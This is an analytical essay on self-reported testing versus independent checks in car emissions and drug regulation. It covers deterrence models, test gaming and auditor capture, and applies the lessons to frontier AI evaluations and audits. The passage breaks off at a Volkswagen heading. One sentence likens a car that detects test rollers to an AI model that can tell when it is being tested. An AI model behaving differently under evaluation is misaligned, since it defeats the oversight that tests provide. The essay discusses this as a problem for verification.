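# Self-Certification and Independent Verification in Emissions and Drug Regulation, and What Carries Over to AI Developers' Claims

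## How test results reach regulators, and who checks them

Car makers measure the exhaust of their own cars, and drug companies run the clinical trials of their own drugs. Government agencies rely on those results when they decide what may go on sale. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, also test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. In all three industries, the company with the most to gain from a good result usually runs the tests.

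Agencies rely on makers' own test results for practical reasons. The maker already has the product, the laboratory and the engineers, and an agency that repeated every test would need a testing operation on the scale of the industry's own. So agencies check only some of the maker's figures. How many they check, and how, differs a good deal between cars and drugs.

Self-certification means that the maker of a product tests it and declares, to a regulator or to the public, that it meets a standard. Independent verification means that someone the maker does not control retests the product, reanalyses the maker's data or inspects how the maker produced the data. Reanalysis requires the raw data, meaning the records behind a reported result, such as the data on each patient in a drug trial or the full logs and transcripts of an AI evaluation.

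### Certifying a car in the United States

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the American limits on vehicle exhaust. Before a new car can go on sale, it needs a certificate of conformity, which the EPA issues only for vehicles that meet its emission rules. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains the Clean Air Act, requires the head of the agency to "test, or require to be tested" the vehicles that a maker submits. This wording allows the EPA to leave the testing to the maker, and for the most part it does.

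The maker sorts its cars into test groups and picks one configuration to represent each group. A driver runs that car on rollers through a laboratory cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust. The car is typically a prototype, sometimes almost hand-made, with careful maintenance and a well-trained driver, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, a trade association. The maker may also apply one set of results to several models and to later model years where the EPA reasonably expects them to perform alike.

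EPA's *Certification and Fuel Economy for Light-Duty Passenger Cars and Trucks* lists nine steps for the paperwork. The maker pays a fee, uploads its data to an EPA database and learns within minutes whether the system has accepted the files. An authorised signatory at the company then requests a certificate for each test group and receives it electronically. Each certificate lasts a year at most. The number of certificates helps explain why so much of this is automatic. The EPA issued more than 3,600 a year for vehicles and engines in 2007 and 2008, according to the TransportPolicy website's page *US*, and its staff audited only some of the applications by hand.

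EPA's *Overview of Certification and Compliance for Vehicles and Engines* describes checks at different points in a car's life. In a confirmatory test, the EPA does its own testing of a vehicle to check the data the maker submitted. It picks some of these tests at random and targets others based on factors such as the maker's compliance history, a thin passing margin or new technology. Production-line tests cover vehicles that have left the assembly line but not yet reached a customer, and in-use tests cover vehicles that customers already drive. MECA reports that in 1999 the EPA cut its requirements before certification and put more weight on in-use testing. That makes sense if the concern is that results from a carefully maintained prototype are a poor guide to a five-year-old car's emissions.

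EPA inspectors may also enter a plant and read the maker's test records, and the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to refuse them. If a sample of new cars fails, the EPA can suspend or revoke the certificate. A suspension stays in force while the maker argues its case at a hearing.

### Type approval in the European Union

European countries approve a car model before sale through type approval, in which a national authority certifies that a prototype meets the EU's safety, environmental and production rules. The approval then holds in every member state. The authority designates laboratories and inspection bodies, called technical services, to do the testing. They may test in their own facilities or on the car maker's premises, as the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) explains.

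The maker pays the technical service directly. The European Commission proposed ending this when it drafted the present rules, according to its question-and-answer page *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*, but EUbusiness reported that the proposal did not survive the negotiations. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, complained that a maker could take its car to any of 28 national authorities, and that technical services often just "witnessed" tests in the maker's own laboratory. The group was arguing for a single EU regulator, so its account is not neutral, and it describes the system before reform. Payment by the maker and tests on the maker's premises both remain lawful.

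The European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) after Volkswagen admitted that software in 11 million diesel cars detected the laboratory test and switched off the emission controls outside it. The Regulation keeps the old structure but adds checks. Technical services must be free of financial pressure from anyone with an interest in the result, though carmakers pay them. They can demand access to a car's software and algorithms. Where the rules allow a range of test conditions, they may choose any value in the range, so a carmaker cannot count on the most favourable one.

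After approval, separate national bodies called market surveillance authorities must buy or borrow cars and test them. Each country must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. An authority that carries out more than five must devote at least a fifth of the minimum to emissions. A country that registers two million new vehicles must therefore run at least 50 tests, at least ten of them on emissions. That is too few to cover every model on sale, so much depends on how well the authorities choose which cars to test.

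The Commission also retests cars at its own expense. It may hire a technical service to do so, but not the one that ran the original test. Makers must give the Commission, free of charge, every parameter and setting needed to replicate the original test conditions. Member states must set penalties for false declarations and falsified results. The Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, though not on top of a national penalty for the same offence.

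In the United States, the EPA issues the certificate of conformity. In the EU, the manufacturer issues a document of the same name, declaring that an individual car matches the approved model. That declaration is self-certification in the plain sense, and the national authority checks it by sampling cars and certificates.

### Approving a drug

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The company, called the sponsor, runs or pays for the trials and applies for approval. Before a trial produces results, FDA medical reviewers advise the sponsor on the trial's design, endpoints (the outcomes it measures) and analysis, according to FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*.

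When the trials are over, the sponsor submits a New Drug Application. It must include reports on all studies, data and analyses, from animal work to the last large trials, along with data from any studies abroad. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. According to *Step 4* of the agency's public guide to drug development, the review team then has six to ten months. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. A supervisor in each discipline then checks their work. Meanwhile, inspectors visit the trial sites and look for evidence that anyone fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. A senior official makes the decision, and the sponsor receives either an approval or a "complete response letter", which rejects the application in its present form.

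An archived FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes much of a reviewer's work as trying to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, which will probably involve reanalysis. A reviewer who disagrees with the sponsor about which patients belong in the analysis can change the group and test the claim again. Sponsors help pay for the reviews through application fees, as the law firm Daeryun Law notes, but the fees go to a government agency, and a sponsor cannot take its application to a rival agency.

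"Self-certification" describes cars better than drugs, although both the EPA and the FDA sign the final document. The EPA retests some vehicles and otherwise certifies on the maker's figures, while FDA reviewers work through the evidence in each application. The claims also differ. A car's emissions are measured against a legal limit, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Deciding whether a drug is safe and effective means judging its benefits and harms in a population, and the sponsor's analysis is one reading of the data among several.

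Yet the FDA depends on the sponsor in a way the EPA does not depend on a car maker, because another laboratory can retest the same car, but the FDA cannot repeat a trial on the same patients. It can ask for more studies, but the sponsor runs those too. Reanalyzing the trial data can reveal errors of method and analytical choices that favor the drug. If someone at a trial site invented the patients, though, reanalysis will reproduce the false result, and only an inspection is likely to reveal the fraud.

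### What AI developers report, and to whom

An AI developer typically reports its tests in a system card, a document published around a model's release that describes the developer's own evaluations of the model's capabilities and safety. The developer chooses the tests, the harness (the software, tools and budget placed around the model during testing), and how much detail to publish. Reading a system card is roughly like reading the summary of a drug application without the full file.

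Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reported that most of them work from public information and publicly accessible products. Public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to gain from the wider auditing they recommend, but they are also among the people best placed to know what the contracts allow.

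The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and the paper places the best current practice at level 1. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out material deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. FDA inspectors go to trial sites to look for deliberate deception. The paper also warns that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. An American car certificate can remain valid for a year because the cars it covers are supposed to match the one the maker tested.

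The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had considered outside checks earlier. Its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) proposed a mix of internal and independent evaluations, in which outsiders could verify developers' own assessments "to the extent that the assessments are made available". That condition limits outside checks because developers decide what to make available, except where a few recent statutes apply.

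| | Cars, United States | Cars, European Union | Drugs, United States | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The maker | A technical service, sometimes on the maker's premises | The sponsor | The developer, sometimes with third-party evaluators |
| Who sees the raw data | The EPA, which may inspect the maker's test records | The approval authority and technical service; the Commission can demand test data and settings | The FDA, which receives them with the application | The developer, and outsiders it admits by contract |
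| Who retests | The EPA | National market surveillance authorities and the Commission | Usually nobody; the FDA reanalyses the data and can require new studies | Anyone, on the public product; evaluators with deeper access, by contract |
| Who pays the checker | The public; makers pay certification fees | The maker pays the technical service; public bodies pay for later retests and may recover some of the cost | Sponsors' fees and public money | Varies, on terms seldom public |
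| Who can block sale | The EPA | The national approval authority; the Commission can step in later | The FDA | No US or EU authority before release |
| Who can punish | The EPA and federal courts | Member states and the Commission | Federal prosecutors and courts | Authorities in places where a statute covers the claim |

Of the features in the table, raw data access, independent retesting and penalties for misreporting most directly affect whether a false claim is discovered and what the consequences are. Raw data show how a maker got from its records to its headline figure. An independent tester needs the product but not the maker's cooperation, and a retest catches a wrong number whatever the cause, as long as the product behaves in the test as it does in use. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the test than on the road, so repeating the same laboratory cycle would have confirmed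 the maker's figures. Penalties apply only once someone has found the falsehood, but the prospect of them can change what a company reports.

A fourth feature, the power to withhold approval, supports the others. The FDA gets complete files because a sponsor that holds back data may not get approval to sell its drug. An evaluator who asks an AI developer for its transcripts has no such power. Even the power to block sales would not be enough for AI, because a developer can use a model internally for months before selling access, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm without being released.

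## The theory of when checking deters false reports

### The deterrence condition

A company that reports a false test result gains something if nobody finds out and pays a penalty if somebody does. The usual way to compare the two comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when the benefit he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and money in other ways. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch and convict the offender, f the penalty in money, Y the income from the offence, and U the value the offender places on a sum of money. The expected value of offending is then

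p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a company that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − p × f. If a false report brings in g more than an honest one, lying pays unless p × f, the chance of detection times the penalty, is at least g.

Suppose a false report is worth 100 to a company. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the fine must reach 2,000 to make lying unprofitable. If the chance is 88 per cent, a fine of about 114 is enough. These figures assume that the company keeps its gain when caught. If the authorities also take back the gain, the fines can fall to 1,900 and about 14 respectively, because the company's total loss is the same.

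Becker concluded from this that if offenders care only about averages, a government can save money by catching very few of them and fining those few heavily. Police and courts cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. He also noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his framework this is true only of offenders who like risk, and the American crime data he cited fitted that description. Those data covered felonies such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence of how a car maker or drug company weighs a small chance of an enormous fine.

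### The inspection game

Becker's condition takes the chance of detection as given. In practice, inspectors decide how often to look, and they look less when they expect to find nothing, as police patrol less when drivers stop speeding. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this changes the conclusion about fines, and he applied the same reasoning to regulated industries and their agencies.

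*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives a compact version of the game. A firm chooses whether to report falsely, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect, neither knowing what the other will do. The firm gains g from a false report but pays a fine of f if the inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a false report earns the inspector a reward r, which might be money, promotion or credit with the public. The calculations below use g = 100, f = 500, k = 10 and r = 50.

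| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reports falsely | Firm: g − f = −400; inspector: r − k = 40 | Firm: g = 100; inspector: 0 |
| Firm reports honestly | Firm: 0; inspector: −k = −10 | Firm: 0; inspector: 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the firm reports honestly. The inspector then has no reason to inspect, and once inspections stop, the firm goes back to lying. In the only stable outcome, the inspector inspects at random and the firm lies at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

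Let s be the share of reports that are false and c the share that the inspector checks. The inspector gains s × r − k on average by inspecting and zero by not inspecting. These are equal when s = k/r, which is 10/50, or 20 per cent. The firm gains g − c × f on average from a false report and zero from an honest one. These are equal when c = g/f, which is 100/500, also 20 per cent.

The fine f appears in the formula for inspections but not in the formula for false reports. If the legislature doubles the fine to 1,000, the inspector checks 10 per cent of reports instead of 20, and firms still lie 20 per cent of the time. Tsebelis accepted that a higher fine may reduce violations for a while, until the inspectors notice and cut back. He argued that a lasting reduction comes from changing the inspector's payoffs. If the cost of an inspection falls from 10 to 5, the share of false reports falls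 to 10 per cent. A rule that makes a sponsor hand over its raw data works in the same direction because it lowers the cost of reanalysis. An inspector who depends on the firm for future work may have a very small r, or a negative one. Researchers have tested the effect of removing that dependence among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The result about fines depends on r being unrelated to f. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In the model, the share of passengers who travel without paying equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. If a check costs 2, raising the fine from 40 to 80 cuts that share from 5 to 2.5 per cent. So a higher fine does reduce cheating when the inspecting body benefits from it. Most regulators' inspectors don't keep the fines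 they collect, though an agency might still get more credit for a bigger case.

An inspector can also do better by committing to a strategy. In the example above, every false report would be a losing bet if the agency were certain to keep checking 21 per cent of reports. Tsebelis thought the police could not exploit this, because they would cut back as soon as violations stopped, but a legal duty to keep inspecting removes that option. Avenhaus similarly concluded that, in arms control, an inspector who credibly announces a strategy in advance can bring about full compliance where some cheating would otherwise persist. The EU's minimum number of market surveillance tests is a commitment of this sort, although it fixes only the number of tests, not how likely they are to find anything.

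Rauhut and Junker tested the game in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Their 196 participants played 30 rounds for money, with half able to steal from one another and half able to pay for inspections. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. The theory predicted that the higher penalty would cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and leave thefts at 50 per cent. Both fell, but inspections fell by less than predicted, and the penalty had a stronger effect on theft than on inspection. They concluded that punishment works because people do not reason as far ahead as the theory assumes.

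The experiment is good evidence against the strict claim that fines change nothing. It's weaker evidence about companies, which have lawyers and years to learn an agency's habits, whereas the participants had 15 rounds at each penalty. Higher fines probably deter some false reporting, but part of that effect probably disappears if agencies respond by checking less.

### What repeated tests add

Both models above treat an inspection as something that always finds a false report. Real tests can miss. Let q be the chance that a single test catches a particular cheat. The test misses with probability 1 − q, and n independent tests all miss with probability (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them catches the cheat is therefore

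1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1 and n = 20, the chance that all the tests miss is about 12 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 88 per cent. The table shows how quickly the fine needed to deter a false report worth 100 falls as the chance of detection rises.

| Number of tests | Chance of detection, q = 0.1 | Fine needed | Chance of detection, q = 0 | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 0% | No fine is enough |
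| 5 | 41% | 244 | 0% | No fine is enough |
| 10 | 65% | 154 | 0% | No fine is enough |
| 20 | 88% | 114 | 0% | No fine is enough |

When q is zero, extra tests do not raise the chance of catching a cheat. The laboratory cycle had a q of about zero against Volkswagen's software. Twenty tests that each have a 10 per cent chance of catching a cheat have about the same combined chance, 88 per cent, as three tests that each have a 50 per cent chance. An agency with a small budget may therefore gain more from designing a better test than from running the old one more often.

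The formula also requires that the tests be independent. Suppose an agency knows that its test catches 10 per cent of cheats. If every cheat has a 10 per cent chance of being caught each time, 20 tests will catch 88 per cent of them. If one cheat in ten is always caught and the other nine never are, 20 tests will catch 10 per cent, the same as one test. Repeating an identical test on an identical car is likely to be closer to the second case. Changing the route, the temperature or the laboratory moves it towards the first.

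The inspection game also changes if an inspection catches a false report only with probability q. The share of false reports becomes k/(q × r), and the share of reports inspected becomes g/(q × f). With the earlier numbers and q = 0.5, both rise from 20 to 40 per cent. With q = 0.1, these formulas no longer apply. Even if a firm expects every report to be inspected, lying gains it 100 and loses it only 50 in fines on average, so it always lies. The inspector expects a reward of only 5 from an inspection that costs 10, so it stops inspecting.

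### Gaming a predictable test

A firm can lower q itself if it knows what the test will be. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, model a seller whose product has a quality that buyers want and that also affects the public, such as fuel economy. Buyers and the government can't observe that quality directly, so they rely on a measure that the seller provides. The seller can spend money to raise the measure by improving the product or by gaming the test. It reaches a given score most cheaply by using each method until a further gain in the score costs the same either way. If each method gets more expensive the more the seller uses it, a stricter target will lead to both more real improvement and more gaming.

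Reynaert and Sallee studied European fuel consumption ratings, which determine a car's official carbon dioxide figure. The ratings came from a laboratory cycle with published speeds and accelerations, so car makers could tune an engine to do well at those speeds. They could also remove optional equipment from the test car, tape over its seams and over-inflate its tyres. Reynaert and Sallee compared the ratings with fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Cars used around 12 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory at the start of the period, and almost 55 per cent more by the 2014 models. The gap grew rapidly after the EU announced carbon dioxide limits in 2007. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the apparent improvement in fuel economy after that was false.

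Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have taken less care to save it than other people. That could affect the size of the gap, but it would explain the gap's growth only if company drivers had become steadily more wasteful. The gap still grew after controlling for car model, season, distance driven and the car's age, and it grew for all ten brands with the most data. In the paper's simulations, regulation roughly tripled what a single firm gains by gaming when its competitors are honest.

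Much of this gaming was not clearly illegal, because the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car. When gaming breaks no rule, f is zero and even certain detection would not deter it. Buyers may not object much either. Reynaert and Sallee found that when a regulation is in force, buyers on balance benefit from gaming, even when it fools them, because firms save on compliance and pass on some of the saving in lower prices. The extra emissions harm other people, who cannot complain as customers.

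Regulators still have good reasons to use predictable tests. A second laboratory can repeat a measurement only if it knows the conditions of the first, and repeating it lets a maker that fails show whether the fault was in the car or in the test. Buyers can compare two models' ratings because both cars drove the same cycle. A maker also has to design an engine years before it goes on sale, and it is hard to justify fining a company for failing a standard it could not have known about in advance.

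A regulator can keep most of the benefits of a fixed test by publishing the range of possible conditions and keeping only the particular draw secret. For example, a maker would know that its car must pass at any temperature between two limits, but not which temperature the tester will choose. Every maker faces the same odds, and the tester can record the conditions so that someone else can repeat the test. EU technical services may already choose any value within a permitted range. Reynaert favours more realistic, randomised tests enforced by third parties, according to the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases. Regulators can also keep the fixed cycle for comparing models and use the variable test to look for cheating.

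Varying the test conditions adds noise, so an honest maker's car will sometimes fail because it was tested on a cold day and a steep hill. The regulator can allow a margin to avoid punishing honest makers, but dishonest makers can use it too.

Random selection also fails if the inspected party can recognise the inspector. Avenhaus reports that Munich's inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, and suggests that one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers spotted them before they could check anyone. A car that detects it is on test rollers has the same advantage, as does an AI model that can tell when it is being tested.

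### Where the models stop

The models assume that firms compare gains with expected losses and have some idea of the odds of being caught. Becker's approach, as he said, does not require perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. But a firm acts on the chance of detection it believes in, so an agency that doubles its inspections without announcing it may deter nobody until firms find out. A company's decisions are also made by individuals. The engineer who adjusts the software may be thinking of a deadline, and may have left by the time the company pays the fine.

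If a test wrongly flags an honest report 1 per cent of the time, 20 tests will flag an honest firm with a probability of about 18 per cent. Honest firms will therefore pay some fines, and deterrence depends on how much more likely a lying firm is to be punished than an honest one. For q = 0.1, the fine needed to deter lying rises from 114 to about 144. Avenhaus extended his ticket model to passengers who had a monthly pass but left it at home, and found that this changed little. In his arms control model, though, false alarms prevented full compliance unless the inspector committed to a strategy in advance.

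A company cannot pay more than it owns, and laws often limit fines. The European Commission can fine at most €30,000 per vehicle. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, that fine deters a false report only if the report is worth less than €1,500 per car to the company. Once the fine is at its limit, deterring more profitable false reports requires a higher chance of detection.

All these calculations also assume that someone can show a report was false. A sponsor that picks the most favorable of several defensible analyses of its trial has not falsified any record, so there may be nothing to fine it for.

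## Experiments and field studies on who pays the checker

A private auditor hired by the firm it audits may lose next year's contract if its report is unfavorable, and European technical services are open to the same pressure. Economists have measured the effect of this pressure on pollution auditors in India, where a second team could repeat the readings, and on garages that test car exhausts, where records show which customers return.

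### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat created a system of private pollution audits in 1996 because inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, seemed ineffective. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The safeguards were strict on paper: audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

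Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (around $800) to carry out. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported.

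The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with the board. It covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants at random into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
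3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

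Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. In the backchecks, 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the backchecks did not. If plants had been cleaning up exactly as much as the law requires, both would have bunched there. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who were only hiding bad results would have had no reason to make clean plants look dirtier, so it seems likely that many simply wrote down a plausible number.

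| | Old system: plant hires auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: extra share of readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with backchecks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and backchecks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
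| Pollution readings within the limit, about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. It also raised the p in Becker's condition, the chance that the authorities learn of an offence. In the old system, about 44 per cent of readings were over the limit but auditors reported only about 16 per cent as over, so roughly one violation in three reached the board. In the new system, about six in seven did. These figures don't account for any clean readings that auditors wrongly reported as over the limit.

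Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. The result therefore can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the new system.

The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. This result is less secure than the one about reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping, because those plants had records of violations and other samples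 from them were also dirty.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The board's enforcement pattern probably explains why. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. Truthful audits made detection more likely for every plant, but only the dirtiest plants faced much risk of a severe penalty, and those were the plants that cut their pollution.

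The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no backchecks can keep the extra money. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with occasional backchecks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee is too low cannot afford to take the measurements.

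Two comparisons give some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Pollution readings from its auditors jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently backchecked also became more accurate at plants in the old system. Neither comparison is randomised, and something else may have changed for the plants in the new system that year. A regulator that copied only the central payment pool would therefore be going beyond the experimental evidence. The pool in Gujarat also held money raised for the study, so the experiment does not show how well a pool would work if the plants paid into it.

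Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300. The board adopted much of the design. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the findings. The scheme requires random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

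India has since written random assignment of auditors into national rules, as described by TaxTMI, a legal information site. The environment ministry notified the rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary that also criticises them for gaps on transparency and on who holds authority. Adoption doesn't show that the design keeps working, and Duflo and colleagues warned that over a longer period the backcheckers might begin to collude with the auditors.

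### Doubling inspections achieved little

During the same period, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, more visits by the board's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance in that group rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues attributed the weak effect of the extra inspections to poor targeting. When the board chooses which plants to inspect, half get fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the board chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They measured the small effect of the extra inspections directly in the experiment, but the factor of three comes from simulations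 in a model fitted to the experiment's data, so it also depends on the model's assumptions about how plants and the board behave.

Suppose that 10 plants in 100 pollute badly enough for the board to penalize them severely. Twenty random visits will reach two of them on average. If the board instead chooses which plants to visit, and its information is good enough that half of its visits go to bad plants, twenty visits can reach all ten.

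This doesn't contradict the success of random assignment in the audit experiment. Assigning auditors at random takes the choice of checker away from plants, which would use it badly, while choosing plants at random stops the board from using what it knows about who pollutes. Duflo and colleagues found, however, that the board had poor information on plants' pollution, and concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions. A regulator that visits only the plants it already suspects will also learn little about the others, which is one reason the EPA mixes random and targeted tests.

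### Garages that test their customers' cars

Most American states leave regular emission tests of privately owned cars to private garages, which the motorist chooses and pays. Inspectors may stop or repeat a test that they think misrepresents the car. This prevents some unfair failures, but it also gives an inspector who wants to help the customer several chances to pass a dirty car.

A garage that inspects cars might have a reason to help them pass, or, if it also does repairs, to fail sound cars and sell the work. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, used records of individual tests in California to see which incentive prevailed, and found that motorists were generally able to give garages and inspectors a reason to help them pass.

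Motorists put pressure on garages mainly by going elsewhere. Hubbard (2001) reported in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that they were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Garages lost more than the business of the motorists they failed. According to *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, an earlier version of the 1998 paper, an independent garage that failed one more car a month over the long run lost an average of 5.6 inspections a month. In the inspection game, this means that the inspector's reward for catching a dirty car was negative. Service stations and new-car dealers lost less, so the strength of the pressure depends on the type of business.

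Cars in these data were not randomly assigned to garages. A strict garage may also be slower or more expensive than its rivals, and a motorist whose car failed may sell it and need no further test. Both would exaggerate how much business a garage loses by testing honestly. Results at other garages suggest that the pressure to keep customers does change what inspectors record. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) compared test results before and after a state tightened its limits. More than half of the cars at risk of failing under the new limits passed immediately, too soon for legitimate repairs to explain it. The number of results also dropped abruptly at the legal limit, much as it did in the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

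<br>

*Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that the changes were consistent with garages using their procedural discretion to help customers. Outright fraud is also possible. Mechanics in Mexico City say the most common way to cheat is to record the exhaust of a clean "donor" car in place of the customer's. The swap leaves patterns in a test centre's records, and a statistician can use them to estimate how common cheating is and the usual size of the bribe.

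Competition can make leniency worse. If one station in a town becomes strict while the others stay lenient, it loses customers and the air gets no cleaner. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied vehicle inspection in Chile, where few stations serve each market. They concluded that the problem is so severe that only a single operator in each market can solve it, and that service quality need not suffer. A single operator doesn't lose customers by failing cars honestly, but motorists can still offer it bribes.

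Some evidence suggests that reputation can encourage accurate auditing. Duflo and colleagues noted that even in Gujarat, some auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices. They also thought that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but pointed to recent American financial history as a sign that concentration is not enough without oversight.

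### How far the results travel

Random assignment makes the Gujarat result unusually strong. The two groups of plants were similar at the start, so the later differences in reporting are very likely due to the new system. The smog-check studies were not randomized, but they found bias in the same direction in a different trade and in richer countries, so it is reasonable to expect some leniency wherever the checked party picks the checker. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because three features of Gujarat probably helped the reform to work.

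First, a lottery needs enough participants to separate auditors from their usual clients. In the first year, 42 audit firms served several hundred plants, so this was possible. With a few large manufacturers and a handful of qualified testers, as in car making or frontier AI, a lottery would keep producing the same pairs. An assigned tester might also hope to sell the company other work. American law restricts the other services that a public company's auditor can offer it, for a similar reason. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive, though that also gives the two sides longer to become friendly.

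Measurement was also simple. An engineer could return to the same pipe with the same equipment and compare the new reading with the auditor's. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proved little, but averages over many readings were good enough to base pay on. No such reading exists for whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, or whether a safety test was demanding enough. Two competent experts can honestly disagree about these questions, so paying one for agreeing with the other would reward guessing the other's answer.

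Finally, the board could penalize the plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of the plants that submitted audits. The Gujarat results give little reason to expect accurate reports to change a firm's behaviour where no authority acts on them.

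## How road measurements exposed Volkswagen

The first evidence against Volkswagen came from measuring its diesels' exhaust on the road. Backchecks like those in Gujarat would not have caught the company, because its diesels ran clean in the official laboratory test no matter how often anyone repeated it.

### How a portable system measures exhaust

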